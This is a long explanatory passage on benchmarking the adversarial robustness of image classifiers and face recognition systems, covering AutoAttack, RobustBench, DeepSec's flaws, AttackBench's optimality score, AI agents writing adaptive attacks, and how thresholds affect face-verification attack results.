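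Some of their CIFAR-10 results, for untargeted attacks at an l-∞ budget of 8/255, show how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack. NES and NATTACK are both score-based attacks. NES estimates the gradient from queries, while NATTACK learns which random changes are likely to fool the model. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
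| Undefended network | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| RSE, which adds random noise inside the network | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| ADP, a group of deliberately diverse networks | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

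ADP and PGD training both reach 56.0% accuracy under FGSM, but under NATTACK ADP falls to 2.4% while PGD training keeps 48.6%. RSE ranks first under NES, but its accuracy drops to 23.5% under BIM. Dong and colleagues attribute RSE's resistance to NES to its random outputs, which make gradient estimates unreliable. The adversarially trained models were the most robust overall, and they also resisted l-2 attacks, which they had not been trained against.

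The curves show that even the ranking of two good defences can depend on the budget. Against white-box attacks, TRADES is more accurate at ε = 0.05, but PGD training is more accurate at ε = 0.15. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, similarly attribute a disagreement between two other research groups to the different budgets they tested. One group had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and the other had found no difference.

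Liu and colleagues extended the benchmark to 55 ImageNet models and added tests with natural changes, such as unusual viewpoints and bad weather. Adversarial training usually made models do worse on these tests. It lowered the accuracy of a large ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, from 84.3% to 78.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 27.1% to 17.7% on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds.

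Croce and colleagues criticise the original ARES study for leaving out some of the best defences and attacks of the time, and for reporting more robustness in a few cases than the defences' own papers did. Their leaderboard, RobustBench, supports the concern about attack strength. It lists TRADES at 53.1% and PGD training at 44.0%, several points below the lowest figures in the table above. Both sources rank TRADES above PGD training, so the ARES study's ranking of the two is more reliable than its exact figures.

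The first ARES ran on TensorFlow and also accepted PyTorch models. thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, from the same Tsinghua group, runs on PyTorch and adds attacks on object detectors. It also includes robust training code and downloadable trained models, and can spread training and testing over several machines. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as October 2023. IBM's *AI Robustness Evaluation System* and some other tools are also called ARES but are unrelated.

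### AutoAttack

RobustBench needs an attack that works on many models without anyone tuning it. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that run in sequence:

- PGD with automatically adjusted step sizes, using the standard cross-entropy loss.
- The same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for minimum perturbations, in its targeted version.
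- Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

The DLR loss divides the model's margin of victory by the spread of its top scores:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label. If the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 1 for dog, and the picture shows a cat, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 10,000, the kind of rescaling that defeated FGSM on the cat-and-dog model, leaves the loss unchanged. Square Attack guards against other ways of hiding the gradient.

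AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. This saves time and produces the worst case for each image. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a model from 2019 classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Foolbox's PGD leaves it with 58% robust accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack's first attack breaks 19 of the 46 images, which leaves 54%, and its second breaks one more, which leaves 52%. The model's official figure on the full test set is 59.53%, so a sample of 50 is useful for comparing attacks but too small for rating a model.

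Researchers sometimes shorten the procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and tests on a quarter of the images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring entries.

AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. It reduced the accuracy of one defence, k-winners-take-all, from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. White-box attacks should account for nearly all of such a drop, because they have access to the model's internals, but Square Attack, a black-box attack, had added at least ten points to it. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

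### RobustBench's rules and leading results

Croce and colleagues restrict the leaderboard to models on which a standard attack has a fair chance of working. An entry must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same answer every time it sees the same image.
- It does not run an optimisation of its own while classifying, since computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

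These rules exclude some defences that might be useful, including randomised ones with mathematical guarantees. Croce and colleagues accept this bias because they know of no standard test that works across such defences, and they promise to relax the rules if one is developed.

Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. The model need not be public. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without this check, but they mark it as unverified. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the ranking uses the lowest accuracy from any evaluation.

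The leading results in spring 2026, according to RobustBench and its package page, were as follows. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | l-∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

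An undefended network on the CIFAR-10 list has 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% when attacked. The top-ranked models still rely on adversarial training, but now use far more data. The top l-∞ model for CIFAR-10 used 300 million synthetic images.

The leaderboard has fallen behind the research. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list, none published after 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a billion-parameter model that is missing from the package page's table. Because the leaderboard ranks only submitted results, its top entry may not be the best result achieved.

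External attacks have changed the ranking. Four entries add a component to a model that is already on the list, either MeanSparse, which filters small variations out of the network's internal signals, or a neural ODE, a layer that follows a differential equation. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent.

| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
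|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 CIFAR-10 model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE on a 2021 CIFAR-10 model | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Every component seems to help under AutoAttack, but after further attacks, each leaves the model slightly less robust than it was without the component. For MeanSparse, the attackers replaced the component's gradient with an approximation. For the neural ODE, they made adversarial examples on the original model and transferred them. AutoAttack's reliability warning applied to the neural ODE but to none of the MeanSparse entries, so a missing warning is weak evidence that a score is right. Researchers should test a gain of one or two points from a new component with an adaptive attack before trusting it.

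Even with a perfect attack, the measurement would rest on the assumption that no change within the 8/255 limit alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, tested this on a small scale in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by showing people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some of the images no longer match their original labels. Their projections for larger models level off at about the same point. On this estimate, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 can rise by about 16 more points, rather than the 26 it would take to reach 100%.

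### Random changes instead of worst ones

Many failures have no attacker behind them. A camera sensor adds noise, but it does not search for the noise that does the most harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, therefore measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model stays correct when a change δ is drawn at random from within a radius γ:

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

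They trained 229 models on seven datasets. They report the average of this probability over the test images that the model classifies correctly without noise, and the share of those images on which the probability exceeds a threshold such as 99%.

Networks withstand random changes far better than worst-case ones. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained in the ordinary way has 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but withstands 97.64% of random changes at a radius of 0.03. The same network trained with PGD scores 46.34% and 99.63%. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for the specialised methods.

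That conclusion depends on leaving out the images that a model gets wrong without noise. Zhang and colleagues leave them out because being consistently wrong is not robustness. Without noise, the ordinary network is 94.85% accurate and the one trained with PGD is 83.83% accurate. Multiplying each accuracy by the network's noise score gives the expected share of all test images that it gets right with noise, apart from the few that noise happens to correct. At a radius of 0.03, this is about 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.12, it is about 44.6% and 79.5%. For a camera with slight noise and no attackers, the ordinary network is therefore the better choice, and adversarial training helps only when the noise is strong.

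High average accuracy offers little protection against an attacker. If 1% of random changes make a model fail on a given image, an attacker who can try 100 of them has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, without using any gradient. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to find one directly.

The probability also depends on the kind of noise the tester assumes. At a radius of 0.1, the ordinary network withstands 61.65% of changes drawn uniformly but only 44.2% of those drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Testers therefore have to report the noise distribution as well as the radius with a probabilistic score, and someone has to check that the distribution resembles the noise the model will encounter in use.

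## How faulty code and unequal budgets distort results

A robustness figure depends on whether the attack code works and how much computation it may use. DeepSec, an early benchmark, had so many faults in its code and experiments that a critic told readers to disregard its main results. A later project, AttackBench, runs many implementations of the same attacks under the same computation limit, which shows how code and computation affect the results.

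### DeepSec and its critic

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) presents a platform for comparing attacks and defences on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The platform contains 16 attacks and 13 defences, according to the project's web page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) criticises both the code and the experiments. Carlini also presented these objections in a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared.

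The main objection to DeepSec is that its attacks never run on the defended models. A user trains an ordinary network, attacks it and saves the changed images, then builds defended versions of the network and tests the saved images on those. These are transfer attacks made without querying the target, although Ling and colleagues described them as white-box. A defended model can resist the saved images just because it differs from the network they were made for.

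Replaying saved images also spoiled the comparison between attacks, because DeepSec kept only the images that had fooled the undefended network. One attack takes a single step towards the label the model considers least likely. It fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those also fooled a network trained with PGD. A many-step version fooled the undefended network on all 1,000, and 16.3% of those also fooled the PGD-trained network. The single-step attack looks more than twice as strong when measured by these percentages, but it fooled the PGD-trained network on about 52 images, compared with 163 for the many-step version.

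The attack code also had faults. The table shows attack success rates on MNIST, in per cent. The budget is a change of up to 0.3 in l-∞ norm, except for JSMA, the saliency map attack, which can change up to a tenth of the pixels.

| Attack | DeepSec | Comparison | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4 | 66 | Carlini's re-implementation, on DeepSec's network |
| JSMA | 76 | 95 | CleverHans |
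| BIM | 75.6 | 100 | Earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4 | 100 | Earlier research |

The FGSM figures are the strongest evidence. The method has almost no settings besides ε, so different settings are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean.

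That spread is itself a problem because DeepSec reported no error bars. If two results each vary by 6.8 points, their difference varies by about 9.6 (6.8 × √2), and a gap of less than about 19 points could be due to chance. Many of the gaps between DeepSec's entries are smaller.

Weak attack code makes every defence look more robust than it is, and a mistake in a defence's own code lowers that defence's score. DeepSec's version of PGD training had at least three mistakes. It mixed unchanged images into the training data where the original method uses only attacked ones, used too small a network, and stopped after 20 passes through the data when the method needs 83. DeepSec then ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above PGD training, the reverse of what earlier studies had found.

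DeepSec's summary scores averaged over threat models as well as attacks. A score of 60% is the failure rate of an unrealistic attacker who picks the l-∞ norm 50% of the time, l-2 45% of the time and l-0 5% of the time, then picks an attack at random.

Some of the budgets were too large to give meaningful results. On CIFAR-10, DeepSec allowed l-∞ changes of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual limit. Other tests went up to 0.6, although a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey. In one MNIST test, the attacker did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. An attacker with the larger budget can still make the smaller change, so a result like this points to a fault in the experiment. The same check is easy to run on any benchmark that tests more than one budget.

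All five DeepSec implementations that Carlini examined, four attacks and one defence, had a significant flaw. CleverHans already contained correct versions of all five, and a comparison with them would have exposed the errors. Carlini advised researchers not to use DeepSec until someone had checked the rest of its code, and to treat its main results only as evidence about transfer attacks.

Neither the DeepSec repository nor the project page contains a response to the critique. In the repository's only update note, the developers say they reorganised the code to make it more readable, and on the project page they invite users to report bugs. Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to 21 May 2019, the month of the critique, and lists 15 open issues.

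### Adaptive attacks

DeepSec's evaluation would still have been flawed even if its code had been correct and it had run the same attacks directly on the defended models. Suppose someone defends the cat-and-dog model (s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, "cat" if positive) by rounding every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The attacker has an l-∞ budget of 0.06, and the image is again (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), with a score of 0.1.

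A minimum-perturbation attack on the undefended model might return (0.48, 0.42, 0.28), which scores −0.02 and so is classified as "dog". The defended model rounds this image back to the original and classifies it as "cat". FGSM also fails on the defended model, because a tiny change to a pixel leaves its rounded value the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. Both attacks are coded correctly, but their failure makes the defence look sound.

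An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, then make each change big enough that the pixel rounds to the next value. The image (0.44, 0.46, 0.24) is within the budget and rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), which scores −0.5. Without the defence, the same image would score −0.26, so the rounding made this attack more damaging.

An adaptive attack is one "adapted to the specific details of the defense" it targets. Such attacks have become the usual standard for testing defences, but researchers still publish some defences without one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, which filters an image to remove adversarial noise. Nobody had tested Sabre with an adaptive attack, and readers could not tell this from the Sabre paper alone. They had to read the code or contact Sabre's developers.

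Adaptive attacks also matter for black-box threats. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) compares four defences under ordinary and adaptive attacks, and identifies a weakness in the leading existing method that appears when the attacker takes the defence into account. The paper warns that evaluations often assume a static or uninformed attacker.

A library can supply parts for an adaptive attack. ART, for example, can substitute an approximate gradient for a step like the rounding above. But even with a flawless library, the user would still have to work out that the changes must exceed half a rounding step, because this requirement depends on the defence.

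### How AttackBench equalises the budget

White-box attacks also differ in how much computation they use. Each step of an attack needs a forward pass through the network, which produces the scores, and usually a backward pass, which produces the gradient. Some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings as they run, so 1,000 steps of one attack can take far more computation than 1,000 steps of another. A new attack may beat an older one in the paper that introduces it just because it used more passes.

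*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all with the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. The implementations came from Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust, and from the attack inventors' own code. Versions for different norms count separately: 6 for l-0, 21 for l-1 (the sum of the sizes of all pixel changes), 42 for l-2 and 33 for l-∞. The attacks targeted five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model in each group.

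AttackBench enforces the limit with a model wrapper, so nobody has to edit the attack's code. The wrapper counts the passes for each image and, once the count reaches 2,000, returns the correct label and a zero gradient. The attack keeps running without an error but makes no further progress.

AttackBench's wrapper also records the smallest successful change found during an attack, which corrects for implementations that return the image from their last step even if an earlier one was better. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it also hides the fault. Someone who calls such an implementation directly receives the last image and may get a worse result than its AttackBench score suggests.

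For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench searches for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds, much as ARES does. The search normally splits the 2,000 passes among ten budgets, so plain PGD gets about 100 steps at each, while a minimum-perturbation attack can use 1,000 steps in a single run.

### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an attack by comparing its robustness curve with the best curve known. To draw the best curve, it takes the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. The score is:

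optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of ρ·ε₀ under its curve. The score therefore measures how much of the possible damage the attack achieved.

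With an accuracy of 0.9 and a largest budget of 10, a useless attack leaves an area of 9. If the attack under test leaves 4.5 and the best curve leaves 3, the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3) = 0.75. (The paper prints ρ(ε₀) in the formula, which would mean the accuracy at the largest budget, but its explanation makes clear that ρ is the accuracy without an attack.)

The score can distinguish attacks that look equal at a single budget. In the earlier five-image example, attack A found minimum perturbations of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, attack B found 0, 6, 11, 7 and 20, and both had a 50% success rate at a budget of 8. The best curve takes the smaller perturbation for each image, which gives 0, 2, 5, 7 and 14, so ε₀ is 14. The area under a curve equals the average perturbation, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀, so the area is 6 for A, 7.6 for B and 5.6 for the best curve. With an accuracy of 0.8, a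 useless attack would have an area of 0.8 × 14, or 11.2. The score divides an attack's reduction from 11.2 by the best curve's reduction, so A scores 5.2/5.6, or about 0.93, and B scores 3.6/5.6, or about 0.64.

The score is sensitive to the hardest image, because that image sets ε₀. If the last perturbation were ten times larger in both attacks (140 for A and 200 for B), A would score 0.995 and B 0.975. The two attacks would then look almost equal, even though B would still do as poorly on the first four images. Comparing scores within one set of models is therefore safer than comparing them across datasets.

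A high score is also weak evidence that an attack comes close to the true minimum. If every attack in the collection misses the same adversarial examples, the best curve is too high and all the attacks look better than they are. This is less likely with around a hundred implementations than with five or six, but an adaptive attack could still beat them all. When someone adds a better attack, AttackBench recomputes every attack's score from the stored curves without rerunning the older attacks.

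### Settings, limits and bugs

Cinà and colleagues average each attack's score over the models for a dataset. On CIFAR-10, the leading attacks scored 98.4% for l-0, 93.2% for l-1, 92.9% for l-2 and 97.6% for l-∞, and none matched the best curve. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step length, and none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

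The same attack can score very differently depending on the implementation. In the table, APGD is the self-tuning version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, and EAD adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack to the l-1 norm.

| Attack | Norm and dataset | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | l-1, CIFAR-10 | Inventors' code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| EAD | l-1, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 70% | ART, 53.3% |
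| DeepFool | l-2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 40.6% | ART, 32.3% |
| APGD | l-2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Inventors' code, 36.2% |
| APGD | l-∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Inventors' code, 39.1% |

Most of the gaps in the right-hand column probably have a cause other than bugs. ART's APGD starts from five random points by default, while the inventors' code starts from one. The extra starts use up passes at each budget, so the search can end before it has tried the smaller budgets. Without a limit on passes, five starts should do at least as well as one. The restarts may not explain the whole gap, since AttackBench recorded only 1,176 passes for ART's version, well short of the 2,000 limit.

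The effect of the limit is clearer with EAD. ART's version used up its allowance on 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes, about five backward for each forward, while Foolbox's version made 923 of each. ART's code is wasteful, but on this evidence it is not wrong, and it might close the gap if allowed more passes.

On ImageNet, the original implementation of APGD uses cross-entropy, the standard loss, while AdvLib's defaults to the DLR loss. Cinà and colleagues noticed this difference when they inspected the code. It is a plausible cause of the gap between the two implementations' ImageNet scores (36% versus 96%), but it may not be the only one, because they score about the same on CIFAR-10 for both l-2 and l-∞. Running both with the same loss would settle the matter. Until then, a reported result for APGD on ImageNet is ambiguous unless it names the loss.

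The limit also puts Carlini and Wagner's attack at a disadvantage. Most implementations take 10,000 steps in each of several runs, and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten them to fit. The attack had one of the lowest l-∞ scores on CIFAR-10, 62.5%, but it used only 1,961 passes, far fewer than most users would run. FGSM scored about the same, 62.9%, because it takes only one step. Its code is probably right, since five libraries agree on the result.

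Real malfunctions are easier to spot in a test that doesn't limit the size of the change, because an attack that can alter an image by any amount should eventually succeed. Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary between labels, succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images for l-1. It had used 659 passes, so the limit on passes cannot be the main cause. The fault must lie in either the code or the choice of starting images.

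Some implementations stopped altogether. Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch that includes a label equal to the number of classes.
- Foolbox's l-0 version of FMN, a minimum-perturbation attack, crashes while projecting an image back into the permitted set.

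A crash at least tells the user that something is wrong. DeepSec's FGSM ran to the end and returned a believable number.

AttackBench's ranking is most useful to someone who will run an attack with its default settings and limited computing time. For that person, a wasteful default matters as much as a bug. The ranking is a poor guide to which library has the most errors, because defaults and the pass limit can account for many of the largest gaps. It may also be biased, since two of AttackBench's authors wrote AdvLib, which does well in it, and members of the team invented the leading l-0 and l-2 attacks. The benchmark's code is public, so other researchers can check the scores.

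### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

A library cannot include adaptive attacks on future defences, so someone has to write one for each new defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and revise their work, can write these attacks instead.

To collect defences, the team chose 211 papers that proposed one and linked to code, then tried to run the code from each. Most of it did not work after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The code from 46 papers did work, which gave the team 51 implementations. The team added 24 defences from a self-study course that presents published ideas in code written to be easy to analyse.

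An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return changed images within the budget. It breaks the defence if the model's accuracy falls to less than half its accuracy on the original images. The figures are the percentages of defences broken. Those for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Opus 4 and the best combination of agents come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), and the row for Sonnet 3.7 comes from the March 2025 version.

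| Agent | Course exercises | Published research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on research code. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the published defences. In the March version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The old software would not protect these defences from a patient human attacker.

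Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, so the models could have seen them in training. This seems to have helped little, since giving an agent the attack paper did not noticeably raise its success rate in the March tests. A success on this benchmark does not necessarily refute the original defence, because the team may have run some defences with poor settings or in simplified form.

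The final results date from mid-2025, and far more capable models have appeared since, so 37% is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of what agents can do now. Even at that level, an agent is useful to an evaluator because anyone can easily check its successes by running the defended model on the returned images and counting the errors.

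## Why face recognition does not fit a classifier's interface

Most attacks in general libraries are written for a model that takes one image and returns a score for each class. Face recognition systems usually extract features from faces instead and decide by measuring how similar the features are (Massoli, Carrara and Amato, 2021). An attack on such a system needs a second image to compare with, a different objective and a different test for success.

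### From photograph to decision

Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, a thesis from the University of Turku, attacks a typical system. It compares two photographs in four steps:

1. Detect. A small network called MTCNN finds the face in each photograph, along with landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.
2. Align. The software uses the landmarks to bring the face into a standard position, then crops the picture to 160 by 160 pixels.
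3. Embed. A larger network turns each crop into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers that represents the face. Photographs of the same person should have similar embeddings.
4. Compare. The software computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It accepts the pair as the same person if the cosine is at least 0.227.

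The cut-off in the last step is the verification threshold. Many systems measure distance instead of similarity and accept a pair when the distance is below the threshold.

### Closed-set and open-set recognition

In closed-set recognition, everyone the system has to identify is in its training data. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat this task as ordinary classification with one class per person. They built closed-set systems by adding a 100-output layer to existing face networks, with one output for each of 100 people. A general library can attack such a model without changes.

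In open-set recognition, the system may have to recognise people who were not in the training data. A border gate, for example, compares a traveller with a passport photograph that its network was not trained on. The network outputs only embeddings, and the system compares the embedding of the new photograph with that of a reference image on file. To identify one person among many, it measures the distance to every reference embedding and chooses the nearest.

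In open-set verification, the correct answer, "same" or "different", describes a pair of photographs, so one photograph can match one reference image and not another. A library that takes one image and one label has no obvious place for the reference image.

### Dodging and impersonation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, measure the squared distance between two embeddings, each scaled to length 1:

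D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

The system accepts the pair if D is below the threshold τ. An attacker changes a photograph x into x′, within a perturbation budget ε, and the system compares x′ with a reference image r. There are two possible goals:

- Dodging: r shows the same person as x, and the attacker maximises D(x′, r) so that the system rejects the match.
- Impersonation: r shows someone else, and the attacker minimises D(x′, r) so that the system accepts a false match.

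The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so it runs from 0 to 4. Yang and colleagues use a squared-distance threshold of 1.432 for ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, which puts the boundary at a cosine of (2 − 1.432)/2 = 0.284.

| Pair | Cosine before attack | Distance before attack | Attacker's goal | Change needed |
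|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.70 | 0.60 | Raise distance to at least 1.432 | +0.832 |
| Different people | 0.05 | 1.90 | Lower distance below 1.432 | More than −0.468 |

Here the impersonator has to move the embedding a shorter distance, but the difficulty also depends on how far a small change in the pixels can move it. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than dodging. Mahmoudifar found the reverse. The strongest attack in the thesis fooled the system on 82.5% of non-matching pairs (impersonation) but only 49.5% of matching ones (dodging).

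FGSM and PGD need little change. The attacker replaces the classifier's loss with the distance D and follows its gradient upwards to dodge or downwards to impersonate. If the reference image is the unaltered photograph itself, D starts at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. A random starting point or a different reference photograph of the same person avoids this.

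### Replacing the Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner's attack is harder to adapt because its penalty compares logits, and an open-set face model outputs only an embedding. ARES, for example, requires differentiable logits for this attack and assumes 1,000 classes by default.

Passing the embedding to the attack in place of logits could produce a false success. Suppose the attack changes a three-number embedding from (0.71, 0.70, 0.08) to (0.70, 0.71, 0.08). The largest number is now in the second position instead of the first, which a classifier's success test would count as a new label. But the squared distance between the two embeddings is only 0.0002, so the face system would treat them as practically identical.

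For dodging, Yang and colleagues replace the penalty with one based on distance:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(τ − D(x′, r), 0)

The weight c works as in the original attack. For the matching pair in the table, the penalty starts at 0.832 and falls to zero when the distance reaches 1.432. Beyond that point, the attack only minimizes the size of the change.

The impersonation version uses max(D(x′, r) − τ, 0), which starts at 0.468 for the non-matching pair. It also needs a small safety margin, because the system rejects a pair whose distance is exactly τ. That distance is enough for a dodging attack to succeed but not for an impersonation attack.

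### How the threshold changes the result

Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold to maximize its accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them matching. This rule gives equal weight to accepting a stranger and rejecting the right person. ArcFace is 99.5% accurate, so it makes about 30 errors. If all of them were false acceptances, it would accept 1% of the non-matching pairs.

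Tong and colleagues instead set the false acceptance rate at 0.001, so the system accepts one non-matching pair in a thousand. This suits a system for which letting in a stranger is a worse mistake than rejecting the right person.

A stricter threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Suppose attacks on the two pairs in the table both end at a distance of 1.38. With a threshold of 1.432, the system accepts both pairs, so the dodging attack fails and the impersonation attack succeeds. With a stricter threshold of 1.30, the system rejects both pairs, and the results reverse even though the images are the same.

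The thesis's results may partly reflect this effect. Mahmoudifar chose the threshold at which false acceptances and false rejections were about equally common, and both rates were 8.3% on the test pairs. This false acceptance rate is about 80 times the one in FACESEC. Such a lenient threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder. But a stricter threshold rejects more matching pairs even without an attack. Holding false acceptances to 1% would have cut the share of matching pairs accepted from 91.7% to 82.1%.

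A success rate on a face system is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold. For this reason, *AdvHat* (2019), which attacks ArcFace with a printed sticker on a hat, reports the similarity before and after the attack instead of a dodging success rate. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) gives ArcFace results at three false acceptance rates, from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

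Copying a threshold from another study is risky even when the face network is the same. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined thirteen methods that alter photographs to protect people from face recognition. Ten used the same four thresholds, which date to at least 2021. With aligned faces, these thresholds gave false acceptance rates of 0.8% to 2.0%, fairly close to the intended 1%. With whole photographs, the rates rose to 2.3% to 5.4%, because shared backgrounds and framing make different people's embeddings more alike. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the thresholds in their own runs of two impersonation methods, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

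### Why alignment belongs in the test

Only one of the thirteen methods was evaluated with face detection and alignment. To measure the effect of these steps, Parlayıcı and colleagues made dodging examples with the momentum attack and tested the same files on face networks with and without them. The attack succeeded on 54.8% of images when they shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, but on only 24.4% when they detected, aligned and cropped the face first.

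Cropping removes part of the adversarial change, but this accounted for only about 5 points of the loss. Most of the loss came from resampling, which calculates new pixel values when software resizes or rotates an image. The attack had tuned its changes to one grid of sampling points, and alignment uses another. On one network, moving the grid by half an output pixel cut the success rate by 55.5 points.

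The remedy is to include alignment in the attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues wrote the alignment step so that gradients could pass back through it to the original photograph, and they varied the landmark positions slightly at each iteration. This raised the success rate on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%. In the attack itself, they changed four lines to replace the function that supplies the embeddings.

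### Can general libraries attack face systems?

Yang and colleagues justify writing a new library by arguing that CleverHans, Foolbox and ARES cannot support their face evaluations "in terms of attacks, defenses and evaluations", but the claim about attacks is too strong. CleverHans included an example that used FGSM to attack the face model FaceNet, as Parisi describes in *Hands-On Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). *AdvFaces* (2019) used that example as a baseline and notes that it handles both dodging and impersonation. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that AdvBox, another general toolbox, also supports attacks on face recognition.

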